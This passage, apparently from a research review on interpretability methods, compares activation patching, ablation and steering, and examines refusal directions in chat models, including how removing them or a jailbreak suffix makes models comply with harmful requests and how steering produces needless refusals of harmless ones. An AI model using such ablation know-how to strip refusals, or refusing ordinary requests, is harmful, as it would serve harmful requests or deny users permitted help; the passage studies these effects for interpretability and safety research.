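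The percentage attributed to a component also depends on the total it is measured against. Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models whether statements were true or false, then replaced the values of one or two neurons with their values on the opposite statement. The margin for the correct verdict fell by 53% to 57%, and they conclude that these neurons carry more than half of the total effect. But swapping the entire statement would reverse the margin, which is a fall of 200%. Measured against that total, the neurons account for 26% to 28% of the effect, which is still a lot for one or two neurons.

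Long responses pose a further problem, because no single token shows whether a reply is, say, in verse. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, score whole responses instead. They collect a response $r$ to a prompt $p$ that asks for prose, and a response $r'$ to a matching prompt $p'$ that asks for verse. They then run the model on $p$, replace one attention head's output $z$ with its output $z'$ on the verse prompt, and compute

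$$\text{score} = \log \pi(r' \mid p;\ z \leftarrow z') - \log \pi(r \mid p;\ z \leftarrow z')$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a response. A high score means that the patched head makes the verse response more likely relative to the prose one. To turn the score into an indirect effect, one would subtract the same difference without the patch, but that is the same for every head and doesn't affect the ranking.

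Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also test two scores that need less computation. Attribution patching estimates the effect from gradients, using two forward passes and one backward pass to cover all the heads. Knockout sets a head's output to zero. They then steer the heads that rank highest under each score.

Heads chosen by patching or its gradient estimate generally gave the best results, and heads chosen by knockout usually did worse than the baselines. One exception was steering Qwen-14B to write in verse with difference-of-means vectors, where average success was 0.36 for heads chosen by knockout, 0.28 for those chosen by patching and 0.17 for random heads. The generally poor knockout results suggest that the heads a model needs may not be the best ones to steer. This evidence is limited, though, because knocking out heads on a request for prose can't show which ones the model needs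 for verse.

### Self-repair and redundancy

A removal test can understate what a component does if other parts of the model compensate. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found such compensation between the layers of Chinchilla 7B and called it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024) attributed it partly to layer normalisation, which rescales the remaining activations, and partly to a small number of neurons that normally oppose the removed component. They judged that this self-repair is noisy and probably has no single explanation.

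Self-repair can be measured by comparing two quantities. Let $o$ be the component's output, $\tilde o$ its replacement, and $u$ the difference between the output matrix's vectors for refusing and complying. Ignoring the final normalisation, the component's direct contribution is

$$D = (o - \tilde o)\cdot u$$

and the repair is $D - R$, where $R$ is the measured loss of margin when later layers run as usual. If a component contributes 4 units directly but removing it costs only 2.5, later layers have made up 1.5. The model's reliance on the component is 2.5, because the later layers are part of the model. The 4 describes what the component writes to the output during normal operation. (This "direct contribution" differs from the direct effect in mediation analysis, which covers everything that bypasses the site.)

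Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair does have a single explanation, and that it isn't a reaction to damage at all. They changed the dose $\lambda$ applied to the important neurons and measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the verdict. The contributions followed

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $\text{own}_r$ doesn't depend on the dose and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed slope. Of the 81 components that the important neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. For 52 of these the slope was negative, so they counteract the neurons even in the unmodified model. When a researcher removes the neurons' signal, this opposition goes away, and the model seems to have repaired itself. Layer normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked.

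The lines, fitted at doses of 1, 0 and $-1$, predicted the results at $\pm\frac{1}{2}$ fairly well ($R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model). This is good evidence against the idea that components stay idle until damage reaches some critical amount. It is weaker evidence for a general law of self-repair, since most of it comes from one true/false task and from components chosen because their weights promote or suppress words about truth. In GPT-2 Small, on a task of picking the right name to complete a sentence, seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed the same law.

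Even with a fixed slope, researchers can miss backups when they examine an intact model. Suppose that $\text{own}_r = 2$ and $\gamma_r = -2$. The component contributes nothing at the normal dose of 1, so removing it alone has no effect. Once the main signal is gone, at a dose of 0, it contributes 2. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds such components by removing the main ones first and then ranking the others by how much the effect of removing each one has grown. On the GPT-2 naming task, this method recovered the backup heads that earlier work had documented.

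Other recent evidence suggests that the backup response can take an indirect route. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backup response grew, and heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped doing so. But when the researchers removed only the retrieval heads' direct contribution to the inputs of selected backup heads, those backup heads hardly responded. This is compatible with Ahmad and colleagues' straight lines, which include indirect routes, but it suggests that the direct connections between two components won't always predict how one responds to losing the other.

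Whatever the mechanism, a researcher who wants to claim that the model doesn't rely on some information has to remove the backups too.

### Learned interchange interventions

All the methods so far need a direction or site chosen in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns one instead. As *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains, the researcher first proposes a simple algorithm that the model might be following, then uses gradient descent to look for a part of the activations that behaves like one of the algorithm's variables. The edit is

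$$h' = h_b + PP^\top (h_s - h_b)$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on a base and a source input, and the columns of $P$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the learned subspace. Patching one neuron is a special case, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of cases in which the edited model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts.

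The edit tests what the model would have done if this one variable had taken its value from the source input. A high score shows that the subspace can transmit the variable's effect, while a low score shows only that this search didn't find such a subspace at this site with this many dimensions.

The search is trained to change the output, whether or not the model normally produces the change that way. Makelov and colleagues (2023) describe cases in which a patched subspace acts through a dormant pathway, which has no effect in normal computation. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2024) dispute this interpretation.

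Tanyel and Ayvaz give a small example of how patching a direction can make it look as if the model uses it when it doesn't. An activation has two coordinates. Changing the input moves only the first, by one unit, and the output depends only on the second, so copying the whole activation from one run to the other doesn't change the output. But patching only the component along the diagonal between the two coordinates moves the activation half a unit along each, which changes the output by half a unit. This happens because the diagonal combines a coordinate that doesn't affect the output with one that the input never changes.

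They also prove a general result. For small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back. For a single pair of inputs, the largest effect that any one direction can have is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w \cdot \Delta + \|w\|\,\|\Delta\|\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the activation and $w$ is the gradient of the output. The whole activation has an effect of $w \cdot \Delta$, so the best direction exceeds it unless $w$ and $\Delta$ point the same way.

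The excess can be large. On the film reviews, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on the last activation before the output, using cross-entropy, a loss that rewards making the source's answer more likely. The learned direction moved the small Qwen model's answer 3.0 times as far as swapping the entire review did. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of the full swap, most of the excess disappeared. Inside the network, DAS trained with cross-entropy also produced effects at sites where copying the whole activation had no significant effect.

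The training objective seems to matter more than where the patching is done. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) reports that Makelov and colleagues recommended patching at bottlenecks, especially the residual stream. But in these results, DAS exceeded the total effect even at the last activation before the output, which is as tight a bottleneck as a transformer has. The method in *Decomposing Representation Space* chooses subspaces that share little information with each other, so its objective does not directly favor subspaces with inflated effects.

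Patching a subspace can have a larger effect than patching the whole activation without the effect being an illusion. If the two inputs differ in two ways, one that raises the margin by 3 and one that lowers it by 1, patching the whole activation raises the margin by 2, while patching a subspace for the first difference should raise it by 3. This is less likely with matched prompts that differ in a single property. Researchers who use DAS should report the effect of patching the whole activation at the same site, and explain any larger subspace effect before counting it as reliance.

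### The case for steering over ablation

Because removal tests can fail in these ways, some researchers prefer to steer. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, studied sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-3-4B that are active when the model speaks as an assistant, plays a character or writes a story. They argue that ablating one feature often gives a false negative. The autoencoder may have split a concept among several features, so removing one leaves the others, and the model may recompute the same information at another token. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they already associated with it. Steering adds a signal, so redundancy doesn't stop it from working. Steering in both directions also shows what the feature promotes and what it suppresses.

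This is a good argument for using steering to find out what a feature can do, but it is weaker as an argument about reliance. If removing a feature leaves the behaviour intact, the model doesn't rely on that feature alone. It may rely on the group of features, and ablating the group at every relevant token would test that. The preliminary check would show that ablation missed something only if there were separate evidence that the model needed the feature.

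Steering also produces false positives, as Danilov and colleagues' control experiment shows. They kept a feature only if a judge model saw a consistent effect in at least 10 of 12 responses for at least two of six combinations of prompt type and steering direction. They then ran the same test on 50 random directions at each of three layers, and 72%, 60% and 40% passed. Most of the random effects were vague, and none brought out the assistant persona as some real features did. So a consistent effect is not informative unless we also look at what kind of effect it is.

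Steering can even produce exactly the intended behaviour through a mechanism that has little to do with the representation of interest. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a single steering vector that improves a model's mathematical reasoning. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector added after the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the original model and a fully trained one. This improvement does not establish that the vector is the model's representation of careful reasoning.

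But no layers remain after that point, so the vector can only change which token comes next. It boosted "To" the most, mainly as the first word of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues left the model unsteered and put "To" at the end of each prompt, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the gain from the vector. The vector mostly worked by changing the opening word, and the model then reasoned as it usually does from that opening. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was smaller and the most boosted word was "Step". When the model always produced its most likely token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector.

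A vector one layer earlier worked differently. In Qwen, it kept more than half of its gain when added after the last block's attention step, which means that much of its effect did not depend on that step. These tests are a mediation analysis of the steering itself. They show how the added vector affects the output, but not whether the unsteered model uses the same route.

### Two studies that steered and removed the same direction

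Few studies report both steering and ablation on the same direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) did so for the language in which a model answers. For each of the 24 layers of Qwen 3.5-2B, Srivastav collected activations on 20,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, found the main directions of variation, and kept the one that best separated the two languages. A steering strength of 1 moved the activation by the average distance between the languages. Ablation set the activation's projection onto the direction to its mean over both languages.

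| Edit | Layer | Share of Chinese characters before | After | After a random push of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer English prompts towards Chinese | 18 | 0.000 | 0.994 | 0.027 |
| Steer Chinese prompts towards English | 18 | 0.890 | 0.001 | 0.866 |
| Remove the axis on Chinese prompts | Early and middle | 0.890 | 0.890 | Not reported |
| Remove the axis on Chinese prompts | 24 | 0.890 | 0.176 | Not reported |

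The steering is clearly specific to the direction, yet removing the axis had no effect until the last layer. Srivastav suggests that language is partly redundant, spread over several directions, which may well be right. Other explanations are possible. For example, Srivastav ablated only one layer at a time, so a later layer could restore the signal from the Chinese text in the prompt.

The two edits also differ in size. The mean over both languages lies about halfway between the two languages, so removal moves a typical Chinese activation about as far as steering at a strength of 0.5. Steering succeeded at a strength of 5 in the English-to-Chinese row and at 2 towards English. Removal therefore moved Chinese activations in the same direction as steering towards English, but perhaps a quarter as far. Steering at 0.5 in the middle layers would show whether the smaller size explains the null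 result.

The large effect at layer 24 is hard to interpret. Steering there often made the model repeat itself, so the layer is generally sensitive to disturbance, and the ablation had no matched random control. Llama-3.2-1B showed the same pattern, with a fall from 0.934 to 0.26 at its last layer, but random pushes in its late layers also partly changed the language. These results are consistent with Srivastav's explanation that both models default to English once the signal for another language is gone, but they do not establish it.

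Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, found stronger evidence of reliance for a different behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B received 100 requests with a mild conflict of values, such as writing a message with an unkind premise. It answered some and responded to 42 with a clarifying question. To find a direction for this behaviour, Jalal-Kamali took the average activation at the end of the prompts that led to clarifying questions, subtracted the average for the rest, and scaled the result to length one. Jalal-Kamali used half of the requests to find the direction and the other half to test it. A panel of six models judged the responses.

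Steering at layer 40, at every token, changed how often the model asked for clarification:

| Steering strength | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The median activation length at that layer was 12.1, so the largest pushes were about as long as a typical activation. The responses stayed fluent even with pushes of that size.

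To test necessity, Jalal-Kamali zeroed the component along the direction at all 80 layers, so that later layers couldn't add it back. Clarifying questions fell from 21 of 50 to 9. When the two halves of the data were swapped, they fell from 23 of 50 to 5. The two halves gave similar directions (a cosine of 0.82), and ablating a random direction instead gave counts of 19 and 23.

The random control is weaker than it seems because it matches the length of the direction, which is one in both cases, but not the size of the edit. An activation of length 12.1 in 8,192 dimensions typically has a component of only about 0.13 along a random direction, so the control removed very little at layer 40. Removing the component along the real direction may have moved the activation much further. A better control would move the activation that same distance along random directions. The steering results have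 no random control.

The fall in clarifying questions could also overstate reliance because ablation sets the projection to zero. If the prompts that the model answered also lie well above zero along this direction, ablation would push every activation past their usual range. Ablation had about the same effect as steering at $-3$, which is weak evidence that the natural projection is modest, though the two edits covered different numbers of layers. Replacing the projection with the average for answered prompts would resolve this doubt.

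Even with these doubts, the combined results support the claim that Llama's requests for clarification probably rely on something along this direction, although 12 of the original 44 clarifying questions remained without it. Steering alone could not support that claim. It is less clear what the direction represents. Part of it may simply represent how ambiguous the request is, since a probe on a much smaller Llama model, which had not written any of the responses, predicted them with a balanced accuracy of 0.72, compared with 0.87 for the larger model.

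### Reading the threshold and the removal effect together

A threshold is more useful when compared with a removal effect measured on the same prompts, at the same layer and tokens, and with the same output measure. We can call a threshold low if it is no larger than the usual difference between the two groups of prompts along the direction, and high if it is several times larger. We can call a removal effect large if removal eliminates most of the margin or most of the behaviour.

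A high threshold with a large removal effect needs careful interpretation. In the invented example with projections of 24 and 20, suppose everything else favours complying by 2 units. The margin for refusing is then 10 and the threshold is 20, five times the difference between the groups. Zeroing the direction lowers the margin by 12 units and ends the refusal, whereas mean ablation lowers it by only 1. The model depends on having a large component along the direction, but that component is almost as large on ordinary requests as on harmful ones, so it can't be the main reason the model refuses one and not the other.

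| | Large removal effect | Small removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Low threshold** | The model relies on the direction for these prompts, and ordinary changes along it are enough to change the answer. Confirm with mean or resampled values and random edits of the same size. | The direction can control the answer, but the model may not use it here, as in case C. Remove possible backups as well before ruling out reliance on the information. |
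| **High threshold** | The model may rely on a large component that it has on most prompts, so the intuitive reading of a high threshold can be correct. If the effect appears only with zeroing, suspect a poor reference value or damage. | Most of the support comes from elsewhere, as in case A, or later layers hardly respond to the direction. The high threshold is no evidence of reliance on it. Joint removal tests for redundancy. |

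## Refusal directions

Refusal gives the strongest evidence that language models rely on a direction, because researchers have both added and removed the same direction in many models. The evidence for reliance comes from the removals. Later studies of refusal show several ways in which judging reliance by the size of an added vector would have given the wrong answer.

### The 2024 experiment

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed difference-of-means vectors from harmful and harmless instructions at many layers and token positions, and kept the one that worked best on a validation set. They then tested it on 100 new harmful instructions and 100 harmless ones.

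Without any edit, the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and few of the harmless ones. Removing the direction throughout the network sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests. Adding the vector at its original length made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Arditi and colleagues also tried subtracting the vector, which allows a direct comparison of steering and removal. These are the results for Llama-3 8B:

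| Edit | Harmful requests: replies with a refusal phrase | Harmful requests: replies judged safe | Loss on the model's own harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.195 |
| Remove the direction | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.213 |
| Subtract the vector | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.441 |

Ablation and subtraction both ended nearly all the refusals, but subtraction more than doubled the loss on harmless text. On a harmful prompt, either edit moves the activation towards those of harmless prompts. On a harmless prompt, the activation has little of the refusal direction to remove, so ablation barely changes it, while subtraction still moves it by the full length of the vector. The loss stayed low after ablation partly because Arditi and colleagues rejected candidate directions whose removal changed harmless answers a lot. Even so, the low loss suggests that general damage to the model did not cause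 the refusals to end.

Figures from the same paper show why the size of an added vector is a poor substitute for removal. Arditi and colleagues calculated the log odds that a model would open its reply to a validation prompt with a typical refusal word. After they removed the refusal direction, the average on harmful prompts was $-4.6$ for Llama-2 70B and $-7.8$ for Llama-3 70B. After they added each model's own vector at its natural length, the average on harmless prompts was $+5.2$ for Llama-2 but only $+0.1$, or roughly even odds, for Llama-3. Judged by addition, the direction seems to matter much less in Llama-3, yet removing it left Llama-3 less likely to refuse than Llama-2. The comparison is rough because these are final log odds rather than changes.

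The effect of removing the direction also depends on the rest of the prompt. Arditi and colleagues tested the edited Llama-2 7B with 12 system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the user's request. It complied with 30.0% of harmful requests on average, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points. Qwen 7B averaged 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. In terms of the linear model, some system prompts seem to add other support for refusal in Llama-2, so the same removal ends fewer refusals. Written reasoning may have a similar effect in the reasoning models in *Beyond a Single Direction*, which partly resisted steering while their chain of thought stayed fixed.

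It is less clear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could stand for harm or danger rather than refusal. In four base models, which have not been trained as chat assistants and do not refuse, harmful prompts already had a much higher similarity to the direction than harmless ones, so a model can have the representation without using it to refuse. Removing the direction also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 1.0 to 5.9 points in all 13 models. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this is because many of the test's questions touch on topics close to those that models refuse to discuss, such as conspiracy theories.

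### Several directions that all work

"A single direction" turned out to mean that one direction is enough, not that there is only one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), used gradient-based optimisation to search for whole regions of activation space in which every direction controls refusal. The regions are cones. A cone consists of all the combinations

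$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_k b_k, \qquad \lambda_i \geq 0$$

of $k$ perpendicular directions $b_i$. To test a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and measured how often the model complied with harmful requests after they ablated each one. They found effective cones with up to five dimensions in every model tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

A threshold along one of these directions says little about the others. Suppose that two perpendicular directions each contribute 3 units to the margin for refusing, and everything else contributes $-4$. The margin is 2, and removing either direction brings it to $-1$, so the model needs both. If the margin changes by 0.5 per unit along the first direction and 0.1 along the second, their thresholds are 4 and 20. The model relies on the two equally, but one appears five times harder to override. (The figures are invented.)

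A five-dimensional cone may not contain five mechanisms. An optimised direction can combine a part of the activation that is large but irrelevant with a part that affects refusal but is normally zero. Ablating that direction shifts both parts, so refusal may change even though neither part was supporting it, much as in Tanyel and Ayvaz's example of patching along a diagonal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, notes in its literature review that Wollschläger and colleagues considered both linear and nonlinear effects when identifying distinct mechanisms. That is a stricter test than checking whether each direction works when ablated alone.

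Wang and Miehling also found that different directions could give similar control. They used three standard methods to extract directions from pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. All three methods worked in Qwen2.5-3B, and two worked in Llama-3.1-8B. A single direction was enough in both models, and adding more dimensions helped little.

### Different kinds of refusal

Wang and Miehling then studied refusals that had nothing to do with harm, by telling the models to refuse every request. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding vectors for this general refusal made the model refuse, but removing as many as five dimensions did not stop it from refusing. In Qwen2.5-3B, removal changed refusals but also made the output much less coherent. Removing the direction for refusing harmful requests had little effect on the general refusals in either model.

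Wang and Miehling conclude that general refusal has a richer geometry. Another explanation is that they chose the wrong vectors for general refusal. They built these vectors from activations at the end of completed responses, some refusing and some agreeing. Such a vector might represent that the text is a refusal, rather than whatever leads the model to refuse. Adding it could then produce refusals even though removing it would not prevent them.

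*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) also divides refusal into parts. It splits the refusal direction of Gemma-2-9B into one group of features related to harmful content and another related to questions about the model itself. When researchers raised each group to its usual level on 50 ordinary questions, the harmful-content features caused 8 refusals and the self-related features caused 7, but the wording differed. The model called learning Spanish "potentially dangerous" with the harmful-content features active, and explained that a language model can't personally learn with the self-related features active.

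The harmful-content and self-related features looked equally important when the researchers added them, but only the harmful-content features had a clear effect when removed. Removing them raised the compliance score on harmful requests by 0.85 (95% interval 0.30 to 1.50). Removing the self-related features raised the score on self-related questions by only 0.20 ($-0.15$ to 0.55). These tests used 10 to 20 prompts each, so the model may still rely on the self-related features.

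### Judging harm and refusing

A model could stop refusing because it no longer represents the request as harmful, or because it no longer acts on that representation. Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated these possibilities in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025). Activations at the last token of an instruction cluster by whether the instruction is harmful, while activations at the tokens the chat format adds after the instruction cluster by whether the model refuses. The two groupings do not always match closely.

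Zhao and colleagues took a direction from each position and steered with it. Steering towards harmfulness could also produce refusals, as one would expect if the model's judgement of harm feeds into its decision to refuse. They therefore designed a task, called reply inversion, in which the two directions should have opposite effects if the model stores the judgement and the decision separately. The effects were opposite. *Minionese* describes another finding from this work, that a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round refusal) can stop a model refusing even though the model still represents the request as harmful.

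A push along the refusal direction may therefore change the response without changing the model's judgement of harm. As an invented example, let $H$ be the model's internal score for harm, let $R = 2H$ be the resulting signal to refuse, and suppose the model refuses when the margin $R - 1$ is positive. With $H = 3$, the margin is 5, so a researcher must lower $R$ by 5 to end the refusal, but $H$ by only 2.5. Setting either one to zero gives a margin of $-1$, so the model relies on both. Lowering $R$ by 5 leaves $H$ at 3, so the size of that push does not measure how firmly the model holds the judgement that the request is harmful.

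Refusals to answer factual questions show a similar separation. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing refusal did not make models produce facts they had failed to give before, and that steering towards refusal did not reliably erase facts they knew. The direction controlled how the reply opened, but the rest of the reply depended on whether the model knew the fact. The paper describes the direction as acting where the model writes its decision to refuse, rather than on the earlier computation that leads to it. The experiments used only 30 questions per group, and the paper leaves steering at earlier layers to future work.

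### How an added vector reaches the output

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha traced the effects of refusal vectors through Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They used activation patching to compare the same prompt with and without steering over a whole response, whereas the method is normally used to compare two prompts at one output token.

At each position in the response, they noted which next token the steered model preferred and which the unsteered model preferred. They skipped positions where the two agreed. At the others, they estimated how much each connection between two components contributed to the difference, using

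$$\text{IE}(u, v) \approx (u - u^*)^\top\, \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{\partial\, m\!\left(H + \frac{i}{T}\alpha S\right)}{\partial v}$$

where $u$ and $u^*$ are the output of the earlier component with and without steering, and $v$ is the input of the later one. $H$ is the unsteered activations, $S$ is the steering vector repeated at every token, and $m$ is the logit of the steered model's token minus that of the unsteered model's token. The sum averages the gradient over $T = 10$ strengths up to the full push, so the estimate doesn't depend entirely on how the model responds at one strength.

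They then averaged the estimates over all positions and responses and built a circuit from the most important connections. To test it, they steered the model but held every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. About 8% to 11% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the steering effect, while the rest recovered almost none of it.

For Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues compared a difference-of-means vector with two vectors trained by different methods. The three vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42. But their circuits overlapped by about 90% or more, and a circuit found with one vector also worked for the others. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect. The vectors are not completely independent, because the text used to train the two trained vectors included responses the model wrote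 while steered with the difference-of-means vector.

Cheng and colleagues also measured which parts of the network carry the steering effect. An attention head selects which tokens to take information from, transforms that information, and adds the result to the residual stream. The researchers held different parts of this process at their unsteered values, or removed the vector's direct contribution to them, and measured how much of the steering effect disappeared. They tested both inducing and suppressing refusal.

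| Part held fixed or removed | Average loss of steering effect | Range across models and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Which tokens the heads read from | 8.83% | 3% to 15% |
| What the heads read from each token | 64.00% | 47% to 96% |
| Direct contribution of the vector to what the heads read | 47.00% | 17% to 86% |
| Direct contribution of the vector to the MLPs (the layers' other main component) | 45.17% | 23% to 76% |

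The vector works mostly by changing the information that attention heads pass on, and hardly at all by changing which tokens they attend to. These results suggest that shifts in attention matter little for steering refusal, although Hahami and colleagues had found that injected vectors attract attention.

Without steering, the model may arrive at refusal differently. Arditi and colleagues studied a string of text that stopped Qwen 1.8B from refusing when appended to harmful requests. The string lowered the activation's similarity to the refusal direction to about the level of harmless prompts, while random strings of the same length did not. The eight heads that contributed most to the direction shifted their attention from the request to the added string, and this shift probably did matter here. The comparison involves different models and only one such string, but it gives a reason not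 to assume that ordinary refusal uses the same circuit as a steering vector.

Cheng and colleagues kept $\alpha$ at 1 in their circuit analysis, so they did not compare the strengths that different vectors need. Their results still suggest why those strengths would differ. In the linear model, a vector's threshold depends on its cosine with the direction to which the margin is most sensitive. If two vectors have a cosine of 0.10 with each other, at least one of them must have a cosine of 0.74 or less with that direction. That vector needs a push at least 35% longer than the most efficient vector would, and possibly far longer. This would be true even if the two vectors acted through the same circuit.

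Much of a vector's length may also contribute little to its effect. Cheng and colleagues set 85% to 96% of the coordinates to zero and kept most of the effect. The trimmed vector is shorter, so the distance needed to steer the model would fall even though the model had not changed. They also found a head in Gemma that counteracted the steering by removing harm-related concepts that the rest of the circuit was promoting. This opposition raises the strength needed, and it depends on how the particular vector interacts with that head.

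### Stronger steering, fewer refusals

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B towards refusal with a single feature. Refusals of harmful requests rose with the steering coefficient up to about 0.3 to 0.5, then fell almost to zero at larger values. This pattern held for both models and all three sets of prompts.

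A large enough push towards refusal can therefore stop the model from refusing. He and colleagues attribute the fall in refusals to the push disturbing the model's activations too much. They counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", so broken text would count as a failure to refuse. Pinto discarded one fitted curve because of a similar collapse.

Their control with a random feature makes this clearer. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused:

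| Model and prompts | No steering | Random feature | Refusal feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, WildGuard | 0.263 | 0.009 | 0.401 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mixed set | 0.417 | 0.003 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-4B, XSTest | 0.685 | 0.023 | 0.950 |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed set | 0.760 | 0.012 | 0.930 |

Steering with a random feature ended almost all the refusals. If the threshold were defined as the strength at which refusals stop, this feature would have one too, but that threshold would not show what the model relies on to refuse. Conversely, Khan and colleagues found that features that never activated on the reference prompts could still produce refusals.

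He and colleagues also conclude that the larger model responds more strongly to steering. This is clear for harmless prompts, where its refusals rose by 26 to 48 percentage points, compared with 5 to 14 for the smaller model. It is less clear for harmful prompts, which the larger model already refused more often before steering. Its refusals rose by more than the smaller model's on two of the three sets but by less on the third.

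### Vectors for other traits

Vectors built for other purposes can also affect refusal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models with vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They measured how often the models gave unsafe replies to harmful requests, with and without simple jailbreak prompts. Depending on the trait, steering raised this rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

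The angle between a trait's vector and the refusal direction predicted the effect well, but the trait's meaning did not. With one type of jailbreak prompt, the cosine between the vector and the refusal direction explained 85% to 91% of the variance in five of the models, but only 2% in Qwen 3B. The reported p-value for Qwen 3B implies only about nine vectors, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Li and colleagues removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, and this consistently reduced the vector's effect on safety.

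If a small push along the self-awareness vector stopped a model from refusing, the reason might be that the vector happens to contain some of the refusal direction. Li and colleagues' results suggest this explanation, which is simpler than concluding that the model's refusals rely on its representation of self-awareness.

They also report that larger models are more sensitive to this overlap, because the regression slopes were steeper. Within the Qwen family, the slope grew from $-125$ at 7B to $-193$ at 32B. However, a vector $v$ with multiplier $m$ moves the activation a distance of

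$$m\,\|v\|\cos\theta$$

along the refusal direction, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two. The regression includes the cosine but not the length of the vector. If larger models have longer vectors, their slopes will be steeper even if each unit of movement has the same effect.

### Finding refusal and removing it

The final problem is that the direction that best reveals whether a prompt is harmful may not be the one that matters most for refusal. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, studied removal at the last layer, where nothing remains but normalisation and the conversion to token scores. They showed that its effect there has an exact formula. For the margin between a refusing token and a complying one, the formula becomes

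$$M' = \tau\left(M - \sqrt{d}\,\kappa F\right)$$

where $\kappa$ is the cosine between the activation and the direction, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $F$ is how much the direction favours the refusing token. The factor $\tau$ is always positive, so it can't change which token wins. The term in brackets has the same form as $M - ps$ in the linear model.

The cosine is measured from zero, but last-layer activations cluster far from zero. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average cosine was $0.32$ on harmful prompts and $-0.28$ on ordinary ones. Setting the component to zero therefore moves harmful prompts only about halfway to the ordinary level, and it moves ordinary prompts as well. After this change, the model still opened 86% of its replies to harmful requests with a refusal. When Dang and Ngo corrected for the offset, the rate of successful attacks rose from 10% to 57%, and the share of ordinary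 answers that changed fell from 44% to 26%. The original removal had a weak effect mainly because it used zero as the reference point, so the weak effect was not good evidence that the model didn't rely on the direction.

In Gemma-2-9B, the uncorrected removal made half of the replies collapse into repetition. Two standard safety judges scored such text in opposite directions, and Dang and Ngo warn that this can create a false effect of 46 points. Their results cover only the last layer, so they don't show that the 2024 removals had the same faults.

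Dang and Ngo also report that, of the directions they tested, the one that best distinguished the two groups of prompts had the least effect when removed. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports a similar result. A probe refitted on activations from before the final normalisation was just as accurate as the original, but pushing along the new direction had half the effect.

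One direction can classify prompts more accurately than another but affect the margin less. Accuracy depends on the difference between the groups relative to the spread within each, whereas the effect depends on the size of the difference and the margin's sensitivity to it. Suppose that harmful and harmless prompts differ by 1 unit along one direction, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group, and by 4 units along another, with a standard deviation of 2. The first direction separates the groups almost perfectly, while the second leaves considerable overlap. But if the margin is equally sensitive to both directions, replacing the harmful value with the harmless one changes the margin four times as much along the second.

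## Honesty and deception directions

Honesty is harder to study than refusal because researchers use "honesty direction" to mean different things. The direction may represent whether a statement is true, how confident the model is in it, whether the prompt includes an instruction to lie, or whether the model is about to deceive someone. A model can repeat a common misconception with full confidence and no intention to deceive, and it can write a false line for a character in a play without lying to anyone. So steering along one of these directions may change the output without showing how much the model relies on the others.

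What a direction stands for depends on the examples behind it:

| Contrasting examples | What stays the same | What the direction may represent |
|---|---|---|
| A right and a wrong answer to the same question | The question and the instructions | Truth, or how familiar the answer is |
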